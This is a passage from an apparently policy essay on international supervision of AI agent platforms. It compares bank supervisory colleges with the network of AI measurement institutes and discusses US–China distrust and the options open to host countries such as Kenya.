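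In that case, though, a large market was pressuring a smaller one. If the United States failed to qualify for an AI certificate, European governments would have to ban American agents that their own hospitals used, and many would probably look for an exception. The scheme also concentrates on the most capable models, so it would need a separate standard for overseeing platforms. Trager and colleagues suggest starting with a small group of countries, which could test such a standard before asking others to join.

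### What the AI institutes do together

Governments already have a standing group for testing AI, which began in November 2024 as the International Network of AI Safety Institutes. In December 2025 it became the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. Its ten members are Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, Britain and the United States.

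The network met in Seoul this year and completed its first best-practice guidance. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) explains that the guidance helps outside evaluators choose tests, draw out a model's full abilities and produce comparable results. Singapore's institute published advice on testing whole AI systems in realistic settings, which is closer to what a platform supervisor would need. The network plans to work on agents next.

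Comparable tests would make it easier for a host country to rely on the home country's results instead of running its own tests. But the network measures AI and does not supervise companies. It has no list of platforms, and its published work does not include a shared procedure for emergencies. Its members also promote their own national interests. In February, NIST (2026), the American standards agency that then housed the US institute, announced that the institute would continue to "advocate for U.S. interests" in the network. Other governments are usually less open about this, and a college would have to work despite these competing interests.

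The network could still be a good place to begin. Without a treaty, its members could add a duty officer in each country and a common form for reporting incidents. They would also have to bring in health and financial authorities.

### Few home countries and many hosts

International bank supervision depends partly on reciprocity. The 29 banks on the 2025 list come from ten countries, most of which are also important hosts to one another's banks. A home authority that hides a problem from supervisors in the other countries may later need their help.

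Leading AI developers are concentrated in the United States and China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The AI Balance of Power* puts private American investment in AI at more than $109 billion in 2024, compared with about $3.3 billion in federal spending on civilian AI research the following year. Most other governments will be hosts for the most advanced models, with little to bargain with except access to their markets. Platforms may be more widely spread, because a Dutch or Kenyan company can build one on a rented model. A supervisory college for that platform would also need information from the model's developer, which would usually be in the United States or China.

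Bremmer and Suleyman write that both governments treat AI as a contest only one side can win. Neither will readily let the other's officials examine its models, and Trager and colleagues warn that states might use an international inspectorate to steal technology. They propose leaving inspection to national regulators and having the international body check only whether those regulators do their job. This protects company secrets, but each government then has to trust the other to report accurately on its own companies.

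The Financial Stability Board (FSB) is some evidence that countries that distrust each other can still cooperate to some extent. China and the United States both belong to it, and it ranks their banks by the same method. But the board can't overcome every political conflict, and Russian authorities have agreed not to take part until further notice. Information about a bank's size and foreign lending is also much less sensitive than information about an advanced model's abilities or which hospitals depend on it.

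The two governments could start by sharing facts about agent platforms that reveal little. Each could tell the other when a platform is failing, if that platform serves the other country's users or trades with its companies' agents, and name an official to call. Neither would have to disclose the model or explain the fault. Such a notice could save hours, and the government receiving it could check it against what its own companies were seeing.

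A country such as Kenya might have hospitals on both American and Chinese platforms but no power over either. Its membership in the network of AI institutes would give it contacts in Washington but not in Beijing. It could press for a seat in each platform's supervisory college. It could also, without anyone else's consent, require its hospitals to own their supplier accounts and practise ordering by telephone.
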